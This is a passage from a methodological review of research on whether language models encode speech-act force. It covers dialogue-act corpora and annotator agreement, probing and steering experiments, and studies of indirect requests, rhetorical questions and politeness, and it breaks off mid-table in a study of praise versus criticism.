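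None of the 42 classes contains only promises or only threats. *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues* gives related definitions. An action-directive tries to get the hearer to do something, an offer commits the speaker to an action if the hearer agrees, and a commit commits the speaker whether or not the hearer agrees. By these definitions, "Pay up or I'll tell your boss" seems to be both an action-directive and a commit, and "I'll help you move on Saturday" is also a commit. Searle distinguishes threats from promises by whether the hearer wants the action done, which these definitions leave out.

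Designers tend to base their tag sets on the conversations they have collected. *Dialogue Acts in VERBMOBIL 2*, from a German project on translating spoken dialogue, reports that the project added tags for commitments and offers only when such utterances first appeared in new travel-planning dialogues.

Some Switchboard labels also depend on wording. "Yes" and "It is" can both confirm the same thing, but the first is labeled a "yes-answer" and the second an "affirmative non-yes answer". "So you can afford to get a house?" has a different label from a question with inverted word order. Shriberg and colleagues write that they wanted labels to provide information about words and grammar. That makes sense for speech recognition, but it makes the labels less useful for testing whether a model represents force, because a probe can distinguish some pairs of classes only by their wording.

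### One exchange from a meeting

*Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?* (Qamar, Tong and Huang, 2025) reproduces a short exchange from the ICSI meeting corpus. One participant says they "can probably schedule ten people uh whenever", which the annotators labelled a statement. Another replies that "it's up to you", also labelled a statement, and adds that there isn't any huge time pressure, labelled an elaboration. Later the first estimates "maybe two weeks", another statement, and the second answers "yeah", an acceptance, and then "oh okay", an acknowledgement.

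Searle's taxonomy would classify the exchange differently. The first remark sounds like an offer to do the scheduling, which would make it a commissive. "It's up to you" leaves the timing to the other person, so it is closer to giving permission than to reporting a fact. The ICSI labels capture neither of these, so a probe that learned them perfectly would classify the offer as a statement. They do separate "yeah" from "oh okay" by how each responds to what came before, a distinction Searle's classes don't make. A dialogue act in this sense is mostly an utterance's place in the conversation, while a speech act is what the speaker has asserted, asked for or committed to.

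### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For Switchboard's 42 classes, Shriberg and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81, and merging the classes into seven groups raised it only to 0.85. *MIDAS, A Dialog Act Annotation Scheme for Open-Domain Human-Machine Spoken Conversations* (2019) uses 23 tags for people talking to a machine and reports a kappa of 0.94 between two annotators.

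These figures don't hold for new material. *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) adapted the ICSI scheme to conversations in which clinicians test patients' memory and reasoning. Three doctoral students labelled 8,250 utterances using 56 labels, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.457. They agreed well on negative answers (0.858) but poorly on whether an utterance was defending or explaining something (0.203).

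Switchboard's higher kappa may be partly due to its rules. Annotators who couldn't tell a backchannel from an agreement were told to mark a backchannel, because backchannels were nearly four times as common. Such a rule raises kappa without making annotators surer what the speaker meant, and labels that depend on wording have the same effect. A high kappa shows that annotators applied a scheme consistently, but the scheme may still miss much of what speakers were doing.

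### The probes of 2020

Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, trained small networks to continue conversations from DailyDialog, then froze the networks and trained a classifier on their internal states. One test used MultiWOZ, a corpus in which people book hotels, restaurants and trains. The classifier had to identify the dialogue act and the subject of the booking together.

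| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always give the commonest label) | 17.0% |
| Average of static word embeddings | 91.6% |
| States of a recurrent network | 89.9% |
| States of a recurrent network with attention | 90.0% |
| States of a transformer | 70.7% |

These results are for the larger networks, which had also trained on Wikipedia. The 90% score is well above 17%, but the classifier did slightly better using only the average meaning of the words. Adding the network's own word embeddings to its states brought the best result to only 92.0%. Saleh and colleagues also trained networks on conversations with the utterances in scrambled order, which made little difference to their probing scores overall.

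Words alone give 91.6%, which leaves little room to detect anything more that the networks had learned. The results could mean that they had learned nothing about acts beyond vocabulary, but this test is too limited to settle that. Half of each label is the subject of the booking, which is especially easy to get from words like "hotel". The classifier was also a small neural network, which is more powerful than a linear probe.

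In *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, Wu and Xiong (2020) examined twelve frozen models, including BERT and GPT-2. The labels were 13 acts by the booking clerk in MultiWOZ, such as greeting, recommending and offering to book. Most models scored above 75% on micro-F1, a measure of accuracy for utterances that can have several labels. Averaged word embeddings did well on MultiWOZ in the other study, so these scores alone are weak evidence that the models represent anything beyond vocabulary.

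The second method gives evidence of how prominent the acts were. It grouped hidden states by similarity, without using any labels, and measured how well the groups matched the annotations, on a scale where random groups score 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.226 for acts and 0.086 for subjects such as hotels or trains, so the act shaped these hidden states more than the subject did, at least in this corpus. But clerks tend to greet people and confirm bookings in stock phrases, and the groups may reflect those phrases. GPT-2 did fairly well with a trained classifier but poorly on the grouping test, so the acts could be decoded from its hidden states even though they weren't prominent there.

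*Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information* (Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar, 2021) added another baseline, an untrained network. On a test of how far a conversation had progressed, an untrained transformer scored 53.0, and the same network scored 42.7 after training. The networks in all three studies were very small by current standards, so their results are now useful mainly for what they show about choosing baselines.

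### Asking models for the label

Qamar and colleagues tested larger models by prompting them for the labels. They gave each model definitions, four worked examples and the surrounding conversation. This measures a model's output, not the contents of its hidden states.

On the ICSI corpus, LLaMA-3.1-70B matched the annotators' label 31% of the time. RoBERTa-base, which is about 560 times smaller but was trained on the corpus, did so 64% of the time. On Switchboard, the figures were 40% and 72%. LLaMA's 40% is barely more than the roughly 37% a classifier would get by calling every utterance a statement of fact, although LLaMA identified some of the rarer classes.

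They looked for the cause in three simpler tasks that labelling seems to require, using LLaMA again.

- On whether an utterance responds to earlier talk or steers what comes next, the model was right 58% of the time. A set of rules based on common short utterances got 67%.
- On whether the speaker was taking the floor, keeping it or leaving it to someone else, the model got 73% and simple rules 84%.
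- On which earlier utterances a remark belonged with, the model found exactly the right set 21% of the time, against 17% for always choosing the previous utterance.

The model also tended to overlook connections with utterances further back. When it made a mistake on one of these tasks, it was more likely to get the dialogue act wrong too. This is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because the researchers computed the correct answers to the first two tasks from the dialogue-act labels. A questionable label could therefore cause the model to be marked wrong on both the task and the dialogue act.

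Two untrained people also did the three tasks on three meetings. Their average kappa against the correct answers was 0.65 for the first task and 0.52 for the third, while LLaMA's was 0.36 and 0.03. The gap on the third task is the study's best evidence that the model was bad at following a meeting, since the names of the 50 labels can't explain it. But the two people weren't asked to use the 50 labels, so there is no human score to compare with the model's 31%.

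### Models, labels or missing audio

Missing audio can't explain much of the failure on Switchboard, because the annotators didn't listen to the calls either. Shriberg and colleagues later had one of their most experienced annotators listen to 44 calls and correct her own labels. She changed 114 of 5,857, or about 2%. When they told her to watch for backchannels that were really agreements, she changed about 10% of the backchannels in another 19 calls. Seeing her old labels may have made her reluctant to change them, but listening would have to change far more labels to explain why a model is wrong 60% of the time.

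Sound matters more in the ICSI meetings. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 31% to 42% when Qamar and colleagues gave it the recordings as well as the transcripts, but RoBERTa reached 64% from text alone.

A model trained on a corpus can learn its conventions, such as when to label a doubtful case "backchannel", whereas a model given only definitions and four examples has to infer them. In the study by Arumugam and colleagues, the best prompted or instruction-tuned language model agreed with the annotators on 48% of utterances. A RoBERTa model trained on 5,000 of the labelled utterances reached 68% on conversations with other patients, and even a linear classifier reached 55%.

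The models' mistakes also resemble the annotators' disagreements. When the models mislabelled an utterance that defended or explained something, they chose plain "statement" 69% of the time, a label on which the trained annotators agreed poorly (kappa of 0.203).

Training didn't solve the problem of rare acts, however. RoBERTa got only 0.266 on *macro-F1*, a score that counts every label equally, so that "commitment" matters as much as "statement". The best prompted model got 0.207, and the linear classifier got 0.157 despite its higher accuracy. These last two scores come from different sets of utterances, so the comparison is rough. "Commitment" was among the rare labels that the language models identified poorly. Studying promises would require a different corpus, with many more of them.

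LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-4 are old models now, and the models that Arumugam and colleagues prompted were small, with at most 30 billion parameters. Current models may therefore score higher. But these results suggest that even a better model, given the same short definitions, could lose many points on conventions it has no way of knowing.

### Intent labels from 49 corpora

In *IntentGrasp*, Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) tested much stronger models. They pooled 49 corpora labelled for "intent", rewrote the labels as clear statements and turned every item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options. All 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 60% on the main set of 12,909 questions. On a harder set of 470 questions, all scored below 25%, and 17 scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing.

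The harder set exaggerates the problem. Yin and colleagues built it from questions that every open model in the study had got wrong, so those models were guaranteed to score low. Selecting questions this way also picks up ones whose official answer is wrong or arbitrary, which would lower the other models' scores too. Nobody measured how well people do on either set, and the human score of 81.1% is an estimate based on figures from the original corpora.

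Qwen3-4B, a small open model, went from 38% to 71% on the main set after training on the pooled corpora, well above the best of the large models. A model this small would be unlikely to overtake the large ones so easily if the task mainly required understanding people, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning how each corpus assigns its labels. The researchers also left out one subject area at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing area. They describe the gains as strong generalisation, but Qwen3-4B gained less than 2.5 points in seven of the twelve areas, which supports the labelling explanation. It gained between 13 and 24 points in three others, so some of what it learned did carry over.

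Intent, as these corpora label it, also differs from force. Many of the 49 corpora contain requests to book flights, answer banking questions or control a device. Their force hardly varies, and the label records what the user wants done, which is closer to propositional content. Other corpora label why a scientist cites a paper or what a piece of propaganda is for. The collection doesn't include Switchboard, the ICSI meetings or DailyDialog. A model could therefore score badly on IntentGrasp and still distinguish requests from promises well.

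### Requests to chatbots

Requests may be rare in telephone talk, but nearly everything people type to chatbots is a request or a question. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) found that about 98% of 2,000 English prompts were directives. The prompts came from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Šekrst and Karlić follow Searle in counting questions as directives, but Switchboard does not, so a fair comparison requires separating questions from requests.

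| | Switchboard | ChatGPT prompts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for something to be done | 0.4% | 67.5% |
| Asking for information | About 4% | 30.9% |

The requests also differ from the standard examples in philosophy. Nobody in the sample wrote an explicit performative such as "I ask you to translate the song". Requests like "Can you translate this song?" fell from 83 of the 1,000 prompts in 2023 to 51 in 2025, and the share of directives with "please" or a similar marker fell from 16% to 11%. Sentence fragments such as "to English" rose from 42 to 89, and prompts with no instruction, only pasted text or code, rose from 38 to 75.

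Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to trust the system to work out what they want. The change may also reflect who was using ChatGPT, since its audience grew enormously in those two years, and people may share unusual conversations more readily than ordinary ones. Language models drafted the annotations and the two researchers corrected them, but they did not calculate a kappa, so it is hard to tell how firm the boundaries between categories are. Directives are so predominant overall that none of this matters much.

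A pasted song lyric has no grammar or vocabulary that marks it as a request. It becomes one because it appears in the user's turn in a chat window and because of what the conversation has already established. Treating everything in the user's turn as a directive would be right about 98% of the time, so an instruction-tuned model could learn that rule very easily. A model that responds helpfully to prompts may therefore be relying on where the text appears. To test whether it can also recognise a request by its force, researchers have to give it requests and other acts in the same position.

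## Requests, assertions and questions that are not questions

A chatbot could respond adequately by treating everything in the user's turn as a request. Mazzaccara and Bernardi ruled out this shortcut by testing single sentences, some requests and some assertions. Each sentence was also either declarative or interrogative, so their 400 sentences fell into four groups. Of the examples below, only "I'd appreciate corrections" is theirs.

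| | Assertion | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | "The second page has two errors." | "I'd appreciate corrections." |
| Interrogative | "Did you know the office shuts at five?" | "Could you correct the second page?" |

The study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several small models: Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). In the base models, hidden states grouped by grammar, so "I'd appreciate corrections" would fall with plain statements. In the tuned models, they grouped by intent, so the same sentence would fall with requests such as "Could you correct the second page?" The change appeared in the middle layers of all three model families.

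### What the grouping shows about base models

Mazzaccara and Bernardi used principal component analysis, whose first component is the direction along which the hidden states vary most. Suppose grammar moves a hidden state 3 units either way along one direction, and intent moves it 1 unit either way along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the first component is grammar and accounts for 90% of the variance. If tuning changes the 3 to a 2 and the 1 to a 3, the variances become 4 and 9, and the first component becomes intent. But intent was present both times, and if nothing else affected the hidden states, a linear probe would separate requests from assertions perfectly before and after tuning.

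The result therefore shows that force became more prominent, not that the base models lacked it. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that base models already have measurable pragmatic competence. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) describes a similar case in moral judgement. Language models often change their verdict on an event when its description changes. A linear probe could already read this moral framing from the hidden states of a base model, but the framing had no causal effect on that model's judgement. In the tuned version it did affect the judgement, and it was 8.4 times as closely aligned with the part of the model that produces the verdict. Tuning had changed how the model used information it already had, and the same could be true of force.

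Grammar is unsurprisingly prominent in a base model. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that syntax remains salient across a wide range of layers, while meaning is clearest in the middle ones. If intent becomes more prominent than grammar in any layers, it is most likely to do so in the middle ones.

One detail suggests that "grouping by intent" is too simple a description. In the base models, declarative requests and interrogative requests were further apart than any other two groups, and after tuning they were the closest. Suppose grammar and intent each simply added a shift, so that the average hidden state of a group was

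m + g·a + r·b

where g is +1 or −1 for grammar, r is +1 or −1 for intent, and a and b are the two shifts. The two groups of requests would then be 2‖a‖ apart, and so would the two groups of assertions. Groups that differ in both respects would be 2‖a + b‖ or 2‖a − b‖ apart, and one of these is always larger than 2‖a‖. The requests could therefore be neither the furthest pair nor the only closest one, at least if distance means the straight line between group averages.

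Grammar seems to have mattered more for requests than for assertions in the base models, and less for requests after tuning. This makes sense if the tuned models learned the grouping from training on requests. In that case, they would have learned something narrower than a general representation of what speakers are doing.

Vocabulary might explain some of the grouping, because words like "appreciate" and "corrections" are common in requests of either grammatical form. It can't explain all of it, because the base models received the same words and didn't group the sentences this way, though tuning might have led the models to give such words more weight. Mazzaccara and Bernardi conclude that the reorganisation explains how tuned models interpret indirect requests correctly, but principal component analysis alone can't establish that. A better test would be to shift the hidden states for "I'd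 appreciate corrections" towards those for the assertions and check whether the model stops offering corrections.

### Passing the salt and lifting a rock

An informal set of experiments from 2026 compared requests ("Can you pass the salt?", "Can you close the window?") with questions about ability that have the same grammar ("Can you lift this rock?", "Can you run a mile?") in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer base model from 2019. The experimenter used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's last step to hidden states from earlier layers, turning them into probabilities for the next token.

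Predictions after requests and ability questions were much the same up to about layer 4 and diverged from layer 5. By layer 8, the probability of "Yes" after "Can you lift this rock?" had reached about 0.43, while predictions after the requests were shifting towards words such as "Sure" and "Please". The experimenter also used activation patching, copying hidden states from one sentence's run into the other's, and found that copying at layer 5 changed the output most. In BLOOM-560m, a small multilingual model from 2022, the largest effects came at layer 9 for requests and layer 20 for ability questions.

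However, the sentences in each pair also have different verbs and objects. A classifier could label these examples perfectly by memorising which verbs go with which label. Different sentences almost always produce different hidden states, so some divergence would appear even if the model did not represent force. Patching doesn't solve this, because copying a whole hidden state copies information about the salt and the rock along with any information about force. The study needs to compare two requests, such as one to pass the salt and one to close the window. If their hidden states diverge just as much at layer 5, that layer may simply be where the model combines the words of a sentence.

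The experiments with mixed languages give some support to this explanation. BLOOM's predictions for the two kinds of sentence differed about 4.5 times as much when the sentences mixed Chinese and English as when they were all in English (0.095 against 0.021 on a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). A small model is unlikely to understand requests better in a mixture of languages. The experimenter suggests that the mixed sentences varied more in their wording and in how they split into tokens.

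Verbs and objects are legitimate clues to an utterance's force. People use them too, and take "Can you pass the salt?" as a request because a dinner guest obviously can. But these experiments can't distinguish a model that has recognised a request from one that has learned which answers tend to follow questions about lifting and running. The labels are also uncertain, since "Can you lift this rock?" is a request if the speaker has dropped a key behind it.

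### The same sentence in two situations

Several studies avoid the problem by keeping the sentence the same and changing the situation, although they test models' answers rather than their hidden states. Orsini and Brunato wrote 30 such pairs in Italian for *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*. In one, Fausto and Margherita are going out to eat and he asks her, "Puoi guidare?" ("Can you drive?"). In the first version Fausto is a bit tired, so he is probably asking her to drive. In the second Margherita has a headache, so he is probably checking that she is fit to drive. Most of the pairs involve requests, and Ruytenbeek notes in *Indirectness* that research on indirect communication has concentrated on indirect requests since the late 1970s.

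Twenty-one Italian speakers and three models from 2024 rated each reading from 1 (implausible) to 5 (very plausible).

| Average rating | Indirect reading, situation favours it | Literal reading, same situation | Indirect reading, situation favours literal | Literal reading, same situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.64 | 2.57 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 2.87 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.23 | 2.27 | 3.50 | 3.10 |
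| Llama 3 8B | 4.90 | 3.80 | 4.27 | 4.53 |

Subtracting the literal rating from the indirect one gives the preference for the indirect reading, and comparing that preference across situations shows how much the situation mattered. When the situation changed, people's preference fell by 2.05 points, GPT-4o's by 2.03, Gemini's by 1.56 and Llama's by 1.36. In the literal situations, GPT-4o matched people on average, rating the two readings equally plausible, although Orsini and Brunato write that all the models struggled to match people there. GPT-4o's ratings also tracked people's fairly closely across items, with correlations of 0.82 for the indirect readings and 0.65 for the literal ones.

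The second situation was meant to make the sentence a simple question, but people still rated the indirect reading about as plausible as the literal one. That is reasonable, since someone who asks whether you can drive usually hopes that you will. The ratings also varied by phrase. "Perché non…?" ("Why don't…?") kept its indirect reading even in the second situation, where that reading scored 4.57 and the literal one 1.29. "Si può sapere…?" ("Is it possible to know…?") switched completely, with 1.00 for the indirect reading and 4.86 for the literal one. An experimenter who trained a probe on these pairs and labelled all 30 literal versions "question" would be using many labels that readers only half accept.

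Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested other indirect speech acts as well as requests in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*. They wrote 120 pairs of situations in Korean. The same statement appears in both situations of a pair, but in one of them it is also a directive, a promise or an expression of feeling. For example, a mother who tells her daughter "Tomorrow's dinner menu is beef steak" is giving information if the girl has asked what they are having, but making a promise if the girl has just said that she wants beef steak. Of 12 models from the 2024 generation, Claude 3 Opus did best, with 72% on multiple-choice questions and 65% when it had to answer in its own words. No model did as well as the people tested, and most models did significantly worse on the indirect acts than on the direct ones.

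### When models read too much into a question

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, tested newer models on everyday questions whose meaning depends on the situation. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model chooses from five possible meanings, including "Please close the window" and "I'm offering to turn on the heater". On 400 difficult items, 12 models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 45% and 67%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. People averaged 88%.

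Arai and Ren's selection of items widened this gap. They kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer. If the human average comes from the same people, it could hardly have been below 80%. From these items they picked a difficult set, partly because models and people had disagreed on them. GPT-4o had written the situations and implied meanings, and in the hardest group people's consensus matched the intended answer only 27% of the time. That group consists largely of items that a language model reads differently from people, so low scores for language models are unsurprising. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

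In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because the description said that the older sibling spoke confidently. In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression for the volume to go down. People took this as a request, but a model chose an apology. In both cases, the model gave the question a nonliteral meaning but based that meaning on one detail of the situation.

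A model may also be able to answer a multiple-choice test like DRInQ from the situation alone, because the wrong answers are meanings that the question could have in other situations. Anyone who knows that a timid guest is near a draughty window might pick "Please close the window" without seeing the question. A useful control would be to leave out the question and measure how far scores fall.

Even so, a model that changes its answer when only the situation changes must carry the difference in its hidden states, because it computes its answer from them. The changed answer is evidence that the model uses this information, which neither the grouping of the 400 sentences nor the layer-by-layer work on GPT-2 provides. But the answers don't show where the information is or whether it takes the same form for requests, promises and compliments. To find out, researchers would have to probe hidden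 states on pairs like these. Kwon came closest, using the hidden states of six models to decode what a sender wanted.

### Rhetorical questions

"Who would ever agree with this?" has the grammar of a question, but someone who says it is usually criticising. Rhetorical questions like this are useful for testing force because they share their grammatical form with genuine questions, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting interrogatives. Yao and colleagues used two existing collections of questions that annotators had marked as rhetorical or information-seeking.

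| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,997 | 971 |
| Rhetorical | 47% | 63% |
| Training examples | 3,200 | 384 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 484 |
| Context | The tweet before | The rest of the paragraph |
| AUROC, probe trained on the same collection | About 0.85–0.9 | About 0.8–0.85 |
| AUROC, probe trained on the other collection | About 0.7–0.8 | About 0.7–0.8 |

The main models were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each question, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token and kept the 64 directions along which the hidden states varied most. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and tried a simpler method, the *difference of averages* between rhetorical and informational questions.

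These scores are well above chance, but Yao and colleagues give no baseline that uses only words. The closest substitute is their result for hidden states averaged over every token in an early layer, which should be close to an average of word meanings. There the difference of averages gave an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65, compared with about 0.8 at the last token in deeper layers. This suggests that the models had combined information from the context rather than just detecting telltale words, although a trained classifier might have scored higher using the words alone.

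### Good transfer with different directions

The two probes found directions for "rhetorical" that are only slightly similar, although the bottom row of the table could suggest that they found the same one in each model. Yao and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. It was typically 0.2 to 0.4, which means angles of about 66 to 78 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the similarity is greater than chance would usually produce.

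It may seem odd that a probe can work well on data from which another probe learned such a different direction. Suppose that rhetorical questions, on Twitter and Reddit alike, tend to have two independent characteristics. They belong to a longer argument, and they use short, punchy phrasing. Suppose too that a model encodes these along directions at right angles, and that on each one the average rhetorical question is one standard deviation above the average informational one. If scores on both follow a bell curve, a probe that reads a single characteristic has an AUROC of

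Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. A probe trained on Reddit might read only the first characteristic and a probe trained on Twitter only the second. Each would score 0.76 on both collections, within the range Yao and colleagues found, even though the two directions had nothing in common.

They also had both probes rank the same test questions and compared the top and bottom fifths of the two rankings. The overlap (questions on both lists divided by questions on either) was often below 0.2 for the top fifth and about 0.3 to 0.4 for the bottom fifth. They infer that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones.

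Even two perfect detectors would show some of this asymmetry between the top and bottom of the rankings. If the Reddit test set has the same mix as the whole collection, about 304 of its 484 questions are rhetorical, and the top fifth of a ranking contains 97. If both detectors ranked every rhetorical question above every informational one but ordered the questions within each type at random, their top fifths would share about 31 questions, an overlap of 0.19. The overlap for the bottom fifths would be 0.37, because there are fewer informational questions. The Reddit results therefore show that the probes agree on little beyond the label itself, but not that rhetorical questions are especially varied. The Twitter questions are more evenly divided, so the class mix can't explain the same asymmetry there.

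Noise also makes directions differ. The Reddit probes had only 384 training examples, and a second sample of that size would have produced a somewhat different direction. Even on the same data, the difference of averages and the trained classifiers overlapped by only about 0.25 in their top fifths. It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from differences between Twitter and Reddit without comparing probes trained on two halves of one collection.

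The top-ranked examples suggest that at least some of the difference is real. At layer 48 of Qwen3-32B, the Reddit direction's top-ranked passage is an argument that people think too well of themselves, with each step introduced by a question like "But what does it accomplish?" The Twitter direction's top-ranked passage is a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking to make other people more interesting. The Reddit direction ranked that paragraph 230th. The Twitter direction's second-ranked passage contains several genuine questions about a dispute over visitation rights, and the annotators did not consider it rhetorical.

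Long passages also tended to score higher on both directions. The top 1% of Reddit examples averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter one, compared with 58.5 for the whole collection. Yao and colleagues interpret the difference between 189 and 126 as a sign that the Reddit direction responds more to extended argument. But 126 is still more than twice the average. People who write long comments may ask more rhetorical questions, and sensitivity to length could be part of what transfers between the collections.

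One reason not to expect a single direction for rhetorical questions is that "rhetorical" means only that the speaker isn't seeking information. The speaker might be asserting something, complaining, joking or, with "Why don't you mind your own business?", telling someone to do something. Searle classifies these as different forces. A model could represent each of them perfectly and still have no single direction for rhetorical questions. The study is therefore good evidence against a single representation of rhetorical questions, but only weak evidence against representations of particular forces.

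Yao and colleagues also tried steering. They gave Qwen3-32B 400 contexts from the Twitter collection, asked it to write a follow-up question, and added the difference of averages to its hidden states. GPT-5.1 rated how rhetorical each question was, from 1 to 10. The ratings rose fairly steadily with the strength of the steering and reached about 7 at several layers. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, though the experiment had no random directions for comparison. The rating criteria included a persuasive tone and tag questions, so a change of style could have raised the scores. The experiment also tested only writing, not whether the same steering would make the model read someone else's question as a criticism and stop trying to answer it.

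### Politeness as force or style

If broad categories such as "rhetorical" mix several acts, narrower directions might be more informative. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 145 linguistic features in English and Chinese, from the past tense to metaphor, including Searle's five classes of speech act. For each feature, they prepared 50 sentences that had it and 50 minimally edited versions that didn't.

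They then measured how reliably each direction in the autoencoder switched on when the feature was present and off when it was absent. The best directions they found for English pragmatic features averaged 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Those for syntax averaged only slightly higher, at 0.79 and 0.87.

Minimal editing works well for grammar. Replacing "is eaten" with "eats" removes the passive and changes little else. A request is much harder to remove this way, because any small edit that stops "Close the window" from being a request will probably also stop it from being an imperative. A direction that seems to represent directives could therefore represent imperatives instead. Imperatives and directives were both among the ten most active features in the upper half of the network, which fits either interpretation.

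Politeness was the only pragmatic feature that Jing and colleagues tested by intervening. When they amplified directions for politeness, GPT-4o judged the output more polite in 60% of cases, against 32% for random directions from the same layer. When they switched the directions off, GPT-4o judged the output less polite in 44% of cases, against 20% for random directions. By their overall measure, politeness had the strongest effect of any feature they reported, ahead of the past tense, linking verbs, causality and simile.

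Their examples suggest that the effect is mostly one of style. When a customer says that they want to place an order, the model normally replies, "May I have your phone number?" With politeness turned up it replies, "Can I please have your email address?", and with politeness switched off, "OK, what is your name?" In all three cases the model asks for a piece of information, so the force is the same. The manner changes, but only slightly between the first two. The directions were also in the model's final layer, just before it chooses a word. A direction there can easily affect how the model phrases a reply, but it comes too late to have much effect on how the model interprets the customer.

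Politeness isn't entirely separate from force, though, since "please" marks "Can you pass the salt?" as a request. Orsini and Brunato suggest that indirect requests became conventional because they impose less. An experimenter could separate politeness from force by using a case where they conflict. "Would you mind having this on my desk by noon?" is polite, but from a manager it is an order. The experimenter could strengthen the politeness direction in an earlier layer and ask the model whether the employee is free to refuse. If the model started to answer yes, the direction would carry some information about force. If it still described an order, only in gentler words, the direction would represent style.

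## Registering what a speaker wants and acting on it

A chatbot may mistakenly answer "Can you pass the salt?" with "Yes" because its hidden states don't mark the sentence as a request, or because they mark it clearly but the reply depends on something else. The reply is the same either way, but the model has to learn the missing information in the first case and only has to use information it already has in the second.

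Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put this distinction into a formula. A model's choice may fall short of the best one available to someone who knew everything, and they split the shortfall in two:

total loss = loss from not acting on its information + loss from incomplete information

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a birdhouse, and a probe on the chatbot's hidden states gives an 80% chance that the sender wants praise. A reply scores 1 if it suits the sender and 0 if it doesn't, so praise scores 0.8 on average and criticism 0.2. If the model criticises, it loses 0.6 by not acting on its own information. It could have scored 1 if it had known what the sender wanted, so it loses another 0.2 to incomplete information, for a total loss of 0.8.

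Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to gpt-oss-20b, an open model, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text. The loss from not acting on its information was 0.467 when the model moved at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. However, they had to infer what the model valued from its moves, and those inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. When the estimates are this inaccurate, a move can look inconsistent with the model's information only because the estimate is wrong. Three of their examples are easier to interpret because the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

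### Praise or criticism

Kwon used messages in which people share something they have made. Each message was written to convey what its sender wanted, which avoids the problem of inferring values. Each of 60 objects appeared in two messages that differed only in their opening, which showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon probed the hidden state at the last position before the reply. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the probe correctly identified what the sender wanted in new wordings 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24, compared with 48% using word counts.

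The 120 messages contain only 16 different openings, and a probe that misclassifies an opening is likely to misclassify every message that uses it, so it is safer to count openings than messages. An accuracy of 74% is about 12 openings out of 16, and coin flips would do at least that well about 4% of the time. An accuracy of 94% is 15 out of 16, which coin flips would match or beat about once in 4,000 tries. The result at layer 6 could be luck, but the results at later layers almost certainly aren't.

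The probe's scores could still partly reflect word meaning, since all eight openings that invite criticism ask for some kind of harsh judgement and Kwon didn't test a baseline of averaged word embeddings. Kwon did test whether the probe was instead detecting explicit requests, since "Be blunt" is a request and "I'm proud of this one" isn't. When the senders who wanted recognition asked for it outright ("please just celebrate this with me"), the probe still scored between 89% and 100% on four models, compared with 69% for word counts.

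In a harder version, no sender said what they wanted. One mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother, and another that it was going in a portfolio. Probes on six models scored 87% to 95%, while a classifier using word counts scored 65%. Messages about birthdays tend to be warmer than messages about portfolios, so Kwon also wrote warm and neutral messages of both kinds. A probe trained only on the warm messages correctly classified 83% of the neutral ones in Qwen2.5-3B but 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of what the probe learned in Llama may therefore have been specific to warm messages.

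### What the models replied

Kwon then checked whether the models' ordinary replies offered feedback. Three of the six often offered it to senders who wanted only recognition. The table shows how often they did so before and after Kwon steered them towards recognition.

| Share of replies offering feedback | Sender wanted recognition | Same, steered | Sender wanted criticism | Same, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
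| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 2% | 77% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 15% | 68% | 42% |

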